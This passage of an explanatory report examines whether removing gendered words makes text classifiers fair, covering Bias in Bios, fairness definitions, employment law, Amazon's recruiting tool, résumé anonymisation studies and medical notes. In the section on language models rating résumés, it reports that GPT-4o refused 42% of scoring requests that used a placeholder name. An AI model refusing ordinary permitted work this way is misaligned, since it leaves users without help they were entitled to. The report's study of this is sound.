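For each of 28 occupations, they then ranked the women twice, once by the norm scorer's probability of "she" and once by the occupation classifier's probability for their true occupation. For surgeons, a negative correlation between the two rankings means that the classifier is more confident about women whose biographies read as more masculine. They then correlated the 28 results with the share of women in each occupation. With averaged word vectors, this correlation was 0.85. The more male-dominated an occupation was, the more the classifier tended to favour women with masculine biographies, while in female-dominated occupations it tended to favour women with feminine ones.

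The overall correlation describes a pattern across occupations and is a poor guide to its strength in any one of them. Among professors, the largest group, the correlation between the two rankings was only about 0.1 with the bag of words and −0.02 with averaged vectors. Cheng and Mackey also looked for biographies that use pronouns such as "they" or "xe", but professor was the only occupation with more than 20 of them, and the results for those 21 people were not statistically significant.

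Developers often equalise TPRs by keeping the classifier's scores and setting a different cut-off for each gender, which leaves this bias untouched. Suppose two female surgeons score 0.6 and 0.4, the second because her biography reads as more feminine, and the cut-off is 0.5. Lowering the cut-off for women to 0.45 may help close the gap with men, but it still excludes the second woman. A cut-off of 0.35 would include her, but the measure would not reflect that benefit. No cut-off can put her ahead of the first woman, so the correlation between the two rankings can't change.

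The table compares this method with two others that change the training. Reweighting gives men and women equal weight within each occupation, and adversarial training penalises the classifier when a second model can work out gender from its predictions. In the last column, the norm scorer ignores words relevant to the occupation.

| Classifier and method | Root mean square TPR gap (points) | Overall correlation | Correlation without occupational words |
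|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, separate cut-offs | 0 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Bag of words, adversarial | 14 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Averaged vectors, separate cut-offs | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Averaged vectors, adversarial | 15 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| BERT, separate cut-offs | 0 | 0.46 | −0.04 |
| BERT, reweighted | 11 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

For the two simpler classifiers, separate cut-offs removed the gap between men and women but left the strongest preference for conformity. Adversarial training weakened that preference but left large gaps in true positive rate. A developer who checks only one of these measures could easily choose a method that does badly on the other.

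"Computer" leans slightly male in the norm scorer, but it also legitimately helps a classifier identify software engineers. For the last column, Cheng and Mackey therefore excluded every word that was significantly more or less common in an occupation than elsewhere, comparing women only with women and men only with men. About 40% of words remained, and the scorer's accuracy fell to 61%. The correlation stayed clearly positive for the bag of words and the averaged vectors with separate cut-offs.

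The bag-of-words classifier gives each word a fixed weight in an occupation's score, so researchers can also check directly whether it uses gendered words. In the six occupations with the greatest gender imbalance, including surgeon and nurse, they found sizeable weights on "wife", "husband", "mom" and "mother". Adding one of these words to a biography changes the score, so this classifier uses gendered words that scrubbing leaves behind.

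For BERT, the correlation almost disappeared once the scorer ignored occupational words. The earlier trends held in this check only for the simpler classifiers, although Cheng and Mackey describe them as unchanged. BERT may have favoured women whose biographies contained more of the occupation's vocabulary, which is also more common in men's biographies. But the stricter scorer is also weaker, so it could have missed a real preference.

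## Why does ignoring gender fail as a fairness rule, and what does it still achieve?

Ignoring gender fails as a fairness rule because a classifier that reads no gendered words can still have different error rates for men and women. This can happen, for example, if female surgeons' biographies differ from male surgeons' in other ways that affect accuracy. Removing gendered words does guarantee that two people whose biographies are then identical get the same result, usually with little loss of accuracy.

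### Where the rule comes from

Before the rule had its present name, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) criticized it in *Fairness Through Awareness* as "fairness through blindness". They explain that it fails because of redundant encoding, which means that other data repeat the deleted information. For example, deleting a man's sex and the sex he is interested in from his Facebook profile would almost surely not hide that he is gay, because an informal study had found a way to predict this from the sexual preferences of his male friends. Redundant encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows it exists.

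Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, use the name "fairness through unawareness" and reject the idea for the same reason. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, express the rule as a mapping from a person's other attributes to a prediction. Let X be the scrubbed text, G the person's gender and Ŷ the occupation that the classifier predicts. The rule holds if the prediction depends on the text alone:

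Ŷ = f(X)

For any given text, gender then makes no further difference to the prediction:

P(Ŷ | X, G) = P(Ŷ | X)

Neither equation restricts X, which can itself depend heavily on gender.

The rule is also harder to apply to text than to a spreadsheet, where gender is a column that a developer can drop. Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, write that the concept "does not neatly translate to unstructured text data". In practice, whether a classifier complies depends on which words are listed as gendered. A classifier whose input includes "husband" satisfies the rule under the eleven-word list used for Bias in Bios, but violates it under a list that contains the word.

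### When scrubbing would be enough

For one occupation, the TPR is an average over the texts that people in it have. Let r(x) be the probability that a classifier labels the text x "surgeon". For female surgeons,

TPR(women) = Σ r(x) P(X = x | woman, surgeon)

where the sum covers every possible text. The formula for men has the same r(x), because the classifier doesn't receive gender. Subtracting one from the other gives

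TPR gap = Σ r(x) [P(X = x | woman, surgeon) − P(X = x | man, surgeon)]

If every scrubbed text is equally probable for a female and a male surgeon, each bracket is zero, and so is the gap. Scrubbing would then be enough, at least by this measure. But leakage violates this condition. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a network on balanced samples to predict gender from scrubbed text, and it was 68.2% accurate.

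The same figure indicates how large a gap the leakage permits. A surgeon classifier could accept exactly those surgeons whose biographies the gender network labels "male". If the network is right about 68.2% of men and 68.2% of women, this classifier recognises 68.2% of the male surgeons and 31.8% of the female ones, a gap of 36.4 points. In general, the largest possible gap is 2a − 1, where a is the best possible gender classifier's accuracy on men and its accuracy on women, averaged. The recurrent network may not be the best possible, so scrubbed biographies allow gaps of at least 36 points on average across the occupations in that test. Real occupation classifiers mostly have much smaller gaps because they learn to recognise jobs, not to select men.

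Leakage does not always produce a gap. The positive and negative terms in the sum can cancel, much as opposing clues did for pastors. The sum is also zero if the classifier does equally well on all the texts whose frequency differs between genders.

### An invented example

Suppose that the phrase "patient education" appears in 40% of female surgeons' biographies and 10% of male surgeons'. A classifier correctly labels 50% of the surgeons whose biographies contain the phrase and 80% of the others. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any phrase:

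TPR(women) = 0.40 × 50% + 0.60 × 80% = 68%

TPR(men) = 0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 80% = 77%

The classifier misses more women even though it reads no gendered words and never guesses anyone's gender. It may do worse on texts with the phrase simply because physicians also use the phrase, which makes the classifier less likely to predict "surgeon".

The gap is the product of two differences. The phrase is 30 points more common among women, and the classifier is 30 points less accurate when the phrase is present, so the gap is 0.30 × −0.30 = −0.09, or −9 points. If either difference were zero, the phrase would cause no gap. For example, a classifier that correctly identified 80% of surgeons with the phrase and 80% of those without it would have a TPR of 80% for both genders.

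The phrase would still leak gender in that case. Someone who guessed "woman" whenever it appeared and "man" otherwise would correctly identify 40% of the women and 90% of the men, an average of 65%. The bag-of-words model scored almost exactly the same on scrubbed biographies. The same amount of leakage can therefore occur with a gap of nine points or with no gap.

Leaving out a protected attribute can even create unfairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. People of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Let A be race, U aggressiveness, X the preference for red and Y the accident rate. A simple linear version is

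X = αA + βU and Y = γU

An insurer that uses only X overcharges drivers of that race. If it also uses A, it can calculate aggressiveness as U = (X − αA) ÷ β and base the price on that alone. In the surgeon example, "patient education" might be common in the biographies of women in every medical job. The phrase would then be weaker evidence against "surgeon" in a woman's biography than in a man's, but a classifier without access to the person's gender can't adjust for this.

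### What other fairness rules would require

Three well-known alternatives concern a classifier's results instead of its inputs.

| Rule | What a surgeon classifier would have to do | Does the invented classifier comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | Receive no explicit gender indicators | Yes |
| Equal selection rates | Label the same share of women and men as surgeons | Depends on how it treats people in other jobs |
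| Equal TPRs | Recognise the same share of female and male surgeons | No: 68% and 77% |
| Counterfactual fairness | Treat each person as it would have if that person had been of the other gender | No, if gender influences who uses the phrase |

Demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates across genders, suits occupation classification badly. A typical sample of 10,000 biographies from Bias in Bios contains about 51 female and 298 male surgeons, or 1.1% of the women and 5.5% of the men. A perfect classifier would therefore break the rule. To label 3.5% of each gender as surgeons, a classifier would have to wrongly include about 110 women with other jobs and miss about 110 male surgeons.

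The rule also permits careless selection. Dwork and colleagues point out that a company could pick members of a group at random rather than by qualification, giving the group a bad track record. But if everyone in the pool is a qualified surgeon, the selection rate and the true positive rate are equal, and these objections no longer apply.

Hardt and colleagues propose requiring equal TPRs across groups, a rule they call equal opportunity. A classifier that makes no errors always satisfies this rule. They show how to adjust an existing classifier to meet it without retraining. The invented classifier rejects 32% of female surgeons. If it randomly accepted 28% of the women it would otherwise reject, the TPR for women would rise nine points to 77%. It would also accept more women who are not surgeons, and it would need each candidate's gender as an input when it makes the decision, which unawareness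 forbids. Hardt and colleagues argue that their rule gives developers a reason to collect better data, because it shifts the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker.

Equal true positive rates (TPRs) for women and men stop the classifier from shrinking the minority gender's share of a profession, but they don't increase that share. If women are 14.6% of the surgeons in the pool, they will also be 14.6% of the surgeons it correctly recognises.

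Counterfactual fairness compares each person with an imagined version of the same person. Kusner and colleagues require, for a woman with the biography x,

P(Ŷ if woman = y | X = x, G = woman) = P(Ŷ if man = y | X = x, G = woman)

for every possible prediction y, and likewise for a man. Checking this takes three steps. An analyst first uses the biography to infer background factors that gender did not cause, then changes the person's gender in a causal model, and finally recalculates everything that gender affects. The result might be a different medical school, specialty or way of writing. Swapping the pronouns tests only a small part of this, and a full test would need a credible causal model of how gender shapes careers.

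The easiest way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to use only information that gender doesn't affect, but few words in a biography clearly qualify. Kusner and colleagues note that if a protected attribute influences the true outcome, predicting that outcome exactly is not counterfactually fair. Gender plainly influences who becomes a surgeon, so even a perfect occupation classifier could fail.

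Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual fairness differs from demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates across groups. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt, 2022) argues that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects this equivalence. It accepts that society, not technology, must settle the main disputes, but argues that this does not excuse ignoring how group membership affects the criteria by which people are judged. The disagreement matters little for occupation classifiers, because a classifier that makes no mistakes can violate either rule.

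### Is a surgical specialty a legitimate clue?

Suppose the phrase in the invented example were "breast surgery", and more women used it because more of them specialised in it. The phrase would give a clue to gender and also describe the surgeon's work, so people could disagree about whether it should influence a decision. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) call a variable affected by gender "resolving" if people accept its influence on the decision as non-discriminatory, and a "proxy" if people think it should not influence the decision. Their use of "proxy" depends on a moral judgement, whereas a word in a biography can be a proxy in the ordinary statistical sense whether or not anyone objects to its use.

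Their example of a resolving variable comes from admissions at Berkeley. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women had applied to more competitive departments. After adjustment for department, women's acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's. Someone who accepts the choice of department as resolving will see no discrimination against women in these figures, but it may not be accepted by those who think discrimination had steered women towards those departments.

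Kilbertus and colleagues also distinguish two starting points. A sceptic objects to any influence of gender on a decision unless it passes through a resolving variable. Someone with the benevolent viewpoint accepts any influence unless it passes through a proxy. The choice matters a great deal for text because most words in a biography are neither clear qualifications, like "surgical residency", nor clearly irrelevant, like "husband". A sceptic would exclude the words in between, while someone with the benevolent viewpoint would keep them.

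Statistics alone can't show whether a predictor uses gender unfairly. Kilbertus and colleagues construct two causal scenarios that produce exactly the same data. In one, gender affects a feature, such as training, which then affects the outcome. In the other, the feature is the sum of a genuine sign of the outcome and a number that records gender, so a score based on the feature in effect awards points for gender. The most accurate predictor is the same in both scenarios, and so is every statistic about it, including the TPR gap. Distinguishing the scenarios requires knowing how the data arose.

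Specialty is still a weaker justification for a gender gap in Bias in Bios than choice of department was at Berkeley, because the task is to recognise surgeons, and a breast surgeon is a surgeon. A classifier that misses her has made a mistake, even if her specialty explains it. But if a hospital needs a heart surgeon, specialty is a real qualification, and a difference in selection rates could be legitimate. A fixed list of words to remove can't account for this, because the same words can be fair evidence for one decision and not for another.

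### What unawareness still achieves

A formal result supports scrubbing. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that if a proxy has no causal effect on the features a classifier reads, leaving out the proxy prevents discrimination based on it. Pronouns nearly meet this condition. Changing "she" to "he" on a web page doesn't change where the person trained or which operations they perform, so deleting the pronoun removes its whole influence on the decision.

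First names are a less clear case. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, varied the names to signal gender and race, and measured the effect on interview invitations. If a name affects who gets an interview, it also affects the jobs that later appear in that person's biography, and deleting the name from the biography doesn't undo that effect.

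Guaranteeing that a classifier doesn't use gender directly is still worthwhile. A developer can confirm from the code, without any test data, that pronouns and titles never reach the classifier. Rules based on results don't provide this certainty, because a gap measured on one set of candidates may be different for the next.

Scrubbing also prevents the crudest abuse, which is explicitly testing for membership of a group and giving its members a worse outcome. This is the first item in Dwork and colleagues' catalogue of discriminatory practices. A system without gender indicators can't test for gender directly, although a determined developer could build a substitute test from the remaining words.

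Removing gendered words usually reduces accuracy only a little. In Bias in Bios, scrubbing them barely changed accuracy and narrowed the gender gaps, although De-Arteaga and colleagues note earlier examples in which removing sensitive attributes did not improve fairness. Minot and colleagues also found that removing low to medium amounts of gendered language from medical notes did little to reduce performance in identifying health conditions.

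### Why fairness checks need gender data

A developer can't calculate a TPR gap without knowing each person's gender. According to the survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), group comparison measures and counterfactual measures can't be applied directly when demographic information is incomplete. A company that deletes every trace of gender when applications arrive could use the invented classifier for years without learning that it recognises 68% of the women and 77% of the men.

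The company can hide gender from the classifier and still keep it in a separate file for auditors. Dwork and colleagues similarly note that their framework can test a classifier for fairness using data the classifier never receives. The Bias in Bios study worked this way.

Correcting a gap is harder without gender data. Kilbertus and colleagues show why with a linear model. Suppose a classifier scores people on their specialty, E, and on another feature of their biography, X, which depends on both gender and specialty:

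X = αG + βE + N

N stands for everything else about the person that affects X. A developer who accepts the influence of specialty but not gender's other effects on X wants to remove only αG. If the classifier receives gender as an input, it can subtract that term. Otherwise the developer could drop X, but that also discards N and whatever X reveals about specialty. Some training methods, such as reweighting, offer a compromise because they use gender labels during training but don't include them in the finished classifier's inputs.

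### The law in the United States and the European Union

National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes two kinds of employment discrimination claim under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964: disparate treatment, which requires proof of intentional discrimination, and disparate impact, which concerns practices that are neutral on their face. Scrubbing helps an employer answer a disparate treatment claim because it is evidence that the system did not use gender directly. It does not answer a disparate impact claim, because a classifier that reads no gendered words and still misses more women is a neutral practice with an unequal result.

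A rule of thumb for disparate impact in US guidelines on hiring tests is that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. If every candidate is a surgeon, the invented classifier passes because its lower selection rate is 88% of its higher one (68 ÷ 77). The bag-of-words classifier that De-Arteaga and colleagues tested on unscrubbed text would fail, at 77% (54.5 ÷ 71).

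The federal government has turned against disparate-impact claims. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the doctrine, which Congress later wrote into Title VII, to the 1971 Supreme Court decision *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such claims lower priority. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) was interpreting the disparate-impact provisions unconstitutionally.

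According to the Justice Department, employers now need to show only that a hiring practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. Claimants must prove that the specific practice caused the unequal outcome and identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal results. An employer using an occupation classifier with high overall accuracy could probably meet its side of that test. Claimants might offer a reweighted classifier as the alternative, since reweighting narrowed BERT's gaps with almost no loss of accuracy.

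The opinion binds federal agencies but is not a court ruling. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that it neither amends Title VII nor ends disparate-impact claims by private individuals or under state law. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders argue that Supreme Court decisions allow both parts of Title VII to operate without conflict. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that the law applies the same test to a résumé-scoring program as to any other screening device, which is whether it measures what the job requires. That test could allow a program to give weight to a relevant specialty, but not to the word "husband".

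The EEOC has since moved to withdraw its guidelines on hiring tests, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (Hsu, 2026) reported on 8 December that the commission had also voted 2–1 to stop collecting figures on the race and sex of companies' workers, which it had used for six decades to look for signs of discrimination.

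Title VII also prohibits employers from using different cut-off scores for men and women on employment-related tests. If courts treat a classifier's score as such a test, employers could not use separate cut-offs to close a TPR gap.

European Union law covers both unequal treatment and unequal results. Directive 2006/54, on equal treatment of men and women at work, prohibits treating someone less favourably because of their sex, as well as apparently neutral practices that put one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can objectively justify those practices. An employer whose classifier put women at such a disadvantage would need a justification even if gendered words had been removed from the text it used. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software that filters job applications as high-risk and requires its developers to examine their data for biases that could lead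 to unlawful discrimination. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

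## Does removing gender work on résumés and medical notes?

Removing names and gendered words from résumés and medical notes makes gender harder to predict but does not hide it. When researchers deleted enough words to hide it almost completely, the text became much less useful, or useless, for the model's intended task. Removal works best on synthetic résumés, where researchers added the bias on purpose. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers built or prompted for an experiment. The exception is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed and abandoned.

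### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014, a team at Amazon began building programs that gave job applicants one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters article, describes the project based on the accounts of five unnamed people. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them on ten years of résumés sent to the company, mostly by men. The models learned to penalise the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to mark down graduates of two women's colleges.

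Amazon edited the models to treat these terms neutrally, but the sources said this did not rule out other forms of discrimination. The models also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", which few editors would think to remove.

The case provides little evidence about how well removal works, because Dastin gives no figures from before or after the edit. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

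It is unclear how much recruiters used the tool. The sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) calls it a trial project.

### Real applications to eight technology companies

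In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) measured the effect of removing gender from real résumés. Their data included 709,000 résumés sent to eight US technology companies, each applicant's self-reported gender, and whether the company called them back.

The researchers paired each man's résumé with a woman's to keep career differences from revealing gender. The two people in each pair had the same level of degree in the same field, similar skills and job titles, and at most two years' difference in experience. This produced 174,000 pairs, or 348,000 résumés.

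Each gender classifier's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen woman's résumé as more likely to be a woman's than a randomly chosen man's résumé. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The simple model in the table uses weighted word counts, and BigBird is a relative of BERT that can process long documents.

| What the researchers removed | Model | AUROC | AUROC within the same job posting |
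|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Names, email addresses and web links | Word counts | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Also gendered words, such as "waitress" | Word counts | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Also hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| The same items | BigBird | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Also the 1,000 most predictive words | BigBird | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Also the 10,000 most predictive words | BigBird | 0.72 | 0.71 |
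| Also the 20,000 most predictive words | BigBird | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Also the 40,000 most predictive words | BigBird | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Removing names, gendered words and hobbies lowered the simple model's score by 0.10, but BigBird scored 0.82 on the same edited text. Parasurama and Sedoc did not run BigBird on unedited résumés, so the effect of these edits on a neural model is unknown.

AUROC can be roughly converted to accuracy. If the scores for men and women follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to about 68% accuracy and 0.82 to about 74%. The 68% figure is close to what De-Arteaga and colleagues found on biographies with occupation balanced. The 74% figure is the nearest available result for a BERT-type model trained to predict gender among people with similar careers.

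Part of BigBird's success came from gaps in the word list. The list included "he", "him" and "her" but not "his", which became one of the strongest signs of a man. "Hopper" was the strongest sign of a woman, probably because of the Grace Hopper Celebration, a conference for women in computing.

The last rows of the table probably make removal look more effective than it is. The researchers trained BigBird once, before deleting any of the predictive words, and then deleted those words only from the test résumés. A model trained on the shortened text could have learned to use other clues.

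They also trained a second BigBird model to predict from a résumé and the job's details whether the company had called the applicant back. Deleting words until the gender score fell to about 0.7 didn't make this model less accurate, but deleting more did. By the time gender was almost hidden, the model was useless for screening. They seem not to have retrained this model either, so a screener trained on shortened résumés might lose less accuracy.

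The measure of usefulness is also flawed because it scores a model on how well it matches the companies' past decisions. If recruiters favoured men, some of the accuracy would be lost because the model was less able to copy that preference. Parasurama and Sedoc don't report whether their screening model treated men and women differently before or after removal.

### Synthetic résumés with a known bias

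The strongest results in favour of removal come from FairCVtest, a collection of 24,000 invented candidates. Each has a biography from Bias in Bios and invented qualifications, such as education and experience. A formula uses the qualifications and the candidate's sector to calculate a score that ignores gender. A second set of scores puts women at a disadvantage. Researchers train a model on the biased scores without giving it the candidates' genders, then check whether it ranks women lower.

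For *Gender and Ethnicity Bias Mitigation in Automatic Recruitment* (2025), Petkova scrubbed the biographies, then used Google Translate to turn them into French and back to try to remove differences in style. The model trained on the original biographies put one woman in its top ten and 23 in its top hundred, while the model trained on the edited ones put five in its top ten and 44 in its top hundred. The top-hundred result is better evidence, because a change of four people in a list of ten could be largely due to chance. Petkova reports no result for scrubbing alone, so it is unclear whether the translation helped.

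*Addressing Bias in LLMs* (Peña, Fierrez and colleagues, 2025) used the same collection to compare two methods. The researchers kept BERT and RoBERTa frozen and trained a small network on top of them to predict the scores.

To find the words that most influenced the predicted score, the researchers moved step by step from a blank text to the real one and added up how strongly the prediction responded to each word. They then masked names and the influential words that seemed to signal gender, such as "husband" and "children", and retrained the network.

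The adversarial method attaches a gender classifier to an inner layer of the network and trains the network to make that classifier fail, without changing the text.

The table shows the 500 candidates with the highest predicted scores. The unbiased scores determine who belonged on the list, and the last two columns give the share of those women and of those men that the BERT version included.

| Training | Women on the list, BERT | Women on the list, RoBERTa | Deserving women found | Deserving men found |
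|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased scores | 51.4% | 52.2% | 79.6% | 76.8% |
| Biased scores | 30.6% | 33.0% | 54.8% | 87.6% |
| Biased scores, masking | 49.2% | 51.0% | 76.4% | 74.4% |
| Biased scores, adversarial | 45.8% | 45.4% | 79.6% | 86.4% |

Masking brought the share of women back to about half. The adversarial method left more men than women on the list but found 83% of the deserving candidates, compared with 78% for the model trained on unbiased scores. Removing gender can't fully explain that advantage, because the unbiased scores contained no gender penalty to remove. In a plot of the network's inner layer, men and women still formed separate groups within each sector, so the adversarial method had not erased gender.

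Simple arithmetic helps explain why removal does so well here. Suppose the biased scores subtract a fixed penalty δ from every woman. A model that is unsure of someone's gender predicts most accurately by subtracting the expected penalty:

Predicted score = merit − δ × P(woman | text)

Suppose a model lowers each candidate's score by δ times the probability it assigns to the candidate being a woman. If the text reveals nothing about gender and half the candidates are women, everyone loses δ/2 and the ranking is fair. Partial leakage does limited damage. If the model guesses gender correctly 70% of the time and is always 70% confident, women lose (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3)δ = 0.58δ on average and men lose 0.42δ, so only 16% of the original gap remains.

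Petkova's error figures fit this account. The predictions differed from the unbiased scores by an average of 0.050 with the original biographies and 0.049 with the edited ones. Editing apparently spread the penalty over everyone instead of removing it, which is enough to make a ranking fairer.

Real résumés are harder to clean than the profiles in FairCVtest. FairCVtest records most of a candidate's merit in separate fields that scrubbing doesn't touch, so deleting words from the biography removes little evidence of merit. On a real résumé, that evidence is in the text itself, so deleting words can remove it.

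Bias in real decisions may also depend on more than gender. If recruiters marked people down for a career break or a degree from a women's college, a model could learn those penalties without inferring gender, and removing pronouns would not remove them. Finally, developers cannot check the result against unbiased scores for real applicants, because none exist.

### Anonymised résumés and current language models

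An employer can now ask a general-purpose language model to rate résumés without training it on past decisions. In tests of this use, whether anonymisation helps depends largely on which clues to gender the researchers put in the text.

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 résumés to a standard Japanese format and paired each with 12 male and 12 female names. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, scored them from 1 to 10. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The gap was 0.14 when the models were told to ignore names and gender, but the reduction was not significant.

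The male and female versions differed only in the name, so removing it made them identical and eliminated almost the whole gap. The experiment shows that the names caused the gap, but it doesn't show that anonymising a real résumé would close one. GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested the clues that remain after anonymisation. They wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore, leaving out names. They then made 4,000 variants by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with a gender and an ethnic group, while keeping the qualifications the same.

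The tested models identified the intended gender with F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.47 with only languages added, 0.77 once activities were included, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

The clues also affected decisions. When 18 models scored the résumés one at a time, the male versions ranked about one place out of eight above the female ones in all four ethnic groups. In head-to-head comparisons with the original résumé, the male versions did better than the female ones only in the Chinese and Caucasian groups.

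However, Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped clues, such as building custom PCs to suggest a man and baking pastries to suggest a woman. In New York University's study of real résumés, deleting hobbies barely changed how well a simple model predicted gender. Tan and colleagues' results therefore show what models can infer from strong clues, not how much a typical anonymised résumé reveals about gender.

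Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, separated the effect of names from the effect of wording. They added names, titles, pronouns and descriptive phrases to 2,484 public résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary. The estimates for the male versions were 1.0% to 2.8% higher.

A further test on 300 of the résumés varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. It used four models, each in two roles, ordinary recruiter and senior recruiter. Masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. In those four, the name, title and pronouns accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap, so deleting them would leave much of the gap.

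Some of the effect of wording may be reasonable, though. One candidate is a "people manager" in the female version and a "technical lead" in the male one. These phrases suggest different jobs, which could pay differently regardless of the holder's gender.

These models can also favour women. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models a company description or told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models then favoured women over men and Black candidates over white ones, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. Removing names from the résumés given to such a model could reduce the number of women selected, even if the decisions became fairer.

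Karvonen and Marks also added college affiliations to anonymised résumés. Models treated graduates of historically Black colleges differently from graduates of mostly white ones. The researchers did not test gender this way, but the name of a women's college could have a similar effect, as it reportedly did at Amazon.

Anonymising a résumé may also fail to hide gender if a language model wrote it from a prompt that included the applicant's name. On Leininger and colleagues' neutralised German résumés, the word-based classifier correctly guessed the gender of the original name 82.5% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 87.7% for Gemini. One of the best clues was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist that the models used more often for women. Applicants can avoid this by leaving their name out of the prompt.

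### Patient notes

Minot and colleagues tested removing gendered words from hospital notes about real patients, using classifiers they trained. They scored the classifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. With equal numbers of men and women and equal accuracy on both, an MCC of 0.2 means 60% accuracy and 0.9 means 95%.

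Researchers first deleted 20 hand-picked words, such as common pronouns, from a collection of about 1,300 documents. With one pass through the training data, the deletion lowered BERT's score for predicting gender from 0.94 to −0.06. With ten passes through the edited text, the score rose to 0.88. Because the collection is so small, the training settings allow at most about 27 updates to the model per pass, which was enough for BERT to learn to use words like "she" but not subtler clues.

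A developer who tests scrubbed text with a briefly trained model could therefore wrongly conclude that the text no longer reveals gender. The same concern applies to the résumé study, which did not train BigBird on text with the later deletions.

For the main experiment, Minot and colleagues used MIMIC-III, a database of more than two million documents about 46,520 intensive-care patients. They ranked every word by how common it was in women's notes and, separately, in men's. If the two ranks are r₁ and r₂, the word's contribution to the difference between the two sets of notes is proportional to

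|1/r₁^α − 1/r₂^α|^(1/(α+1)), with α = 1/3

This measure gives common words more weight. A word ranked 10th for one gender and 1,000th for the other adds about three times as much to the total difference as a word ranked 1,000th and 100,000th. The researchers then deleted words, starting with the largest contributors, until they had removed a chosen share of that total.

The top 268 words accounted for 10% of the difference. Deleting them cut the gender-prediction score from above 0.9 to about 0.2, and the score reached zero when the deleted words accounted for about 80% of the difference.

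The deletions affected diagnosis much less. The researchers trained classifiers for the ten most common conditions. Before any deletions, the classifiers' scores ranged from 0.23 for urinary tract infection to 0.67 for coronary artery disease. For six of the ten, performance did not drop noticeably until the deletions covered about 80% of the difference. At 70%, most of the classifiers had lost between 5% and 40% of their original score.

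The classifier for urinary tract infection lost all its predictive power. It had been the weakest of the ten from the start, but also the only one for a condition more common in women, who made up 61% of the patients with it. Minot and colleagues suggest that anatomical differences may explain the loss. A patient's sex affects how likely some diseases are and how they appear, so a model that can't detect sex may make worse diagnoses.

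Removing words that reveal gender can also delete medical facts. The words that most distinguished women's notes from men's included "hysterectomy", "hypothyroidism" and "Flomax", a drug often prescribed for prostate problems. A doctor or a program that checks for drug interactions would need to know about hypothyroidism or Flomax use, whatever the patient's sex.

Removing gendered words also doesn't correct bias in the diagnoses themselves. Minot and colleagues cite research in which men with coronary artery disease received treatment more often than women with equally severe symptoms. If doctors also overlook a disease more often in women, a classifier trained on their records will learn to do the same, as long as the records describe women's symptoms differently from men's.

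The method produces a readable list, so a hospital could review it and delete only social words such as "husband" and "daughter". But the medical terms left in the notes would still reveal many patients' sex, sometimes through a single word such as "hysterectomy".

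## Do newer large language models infer gender from neutral text?

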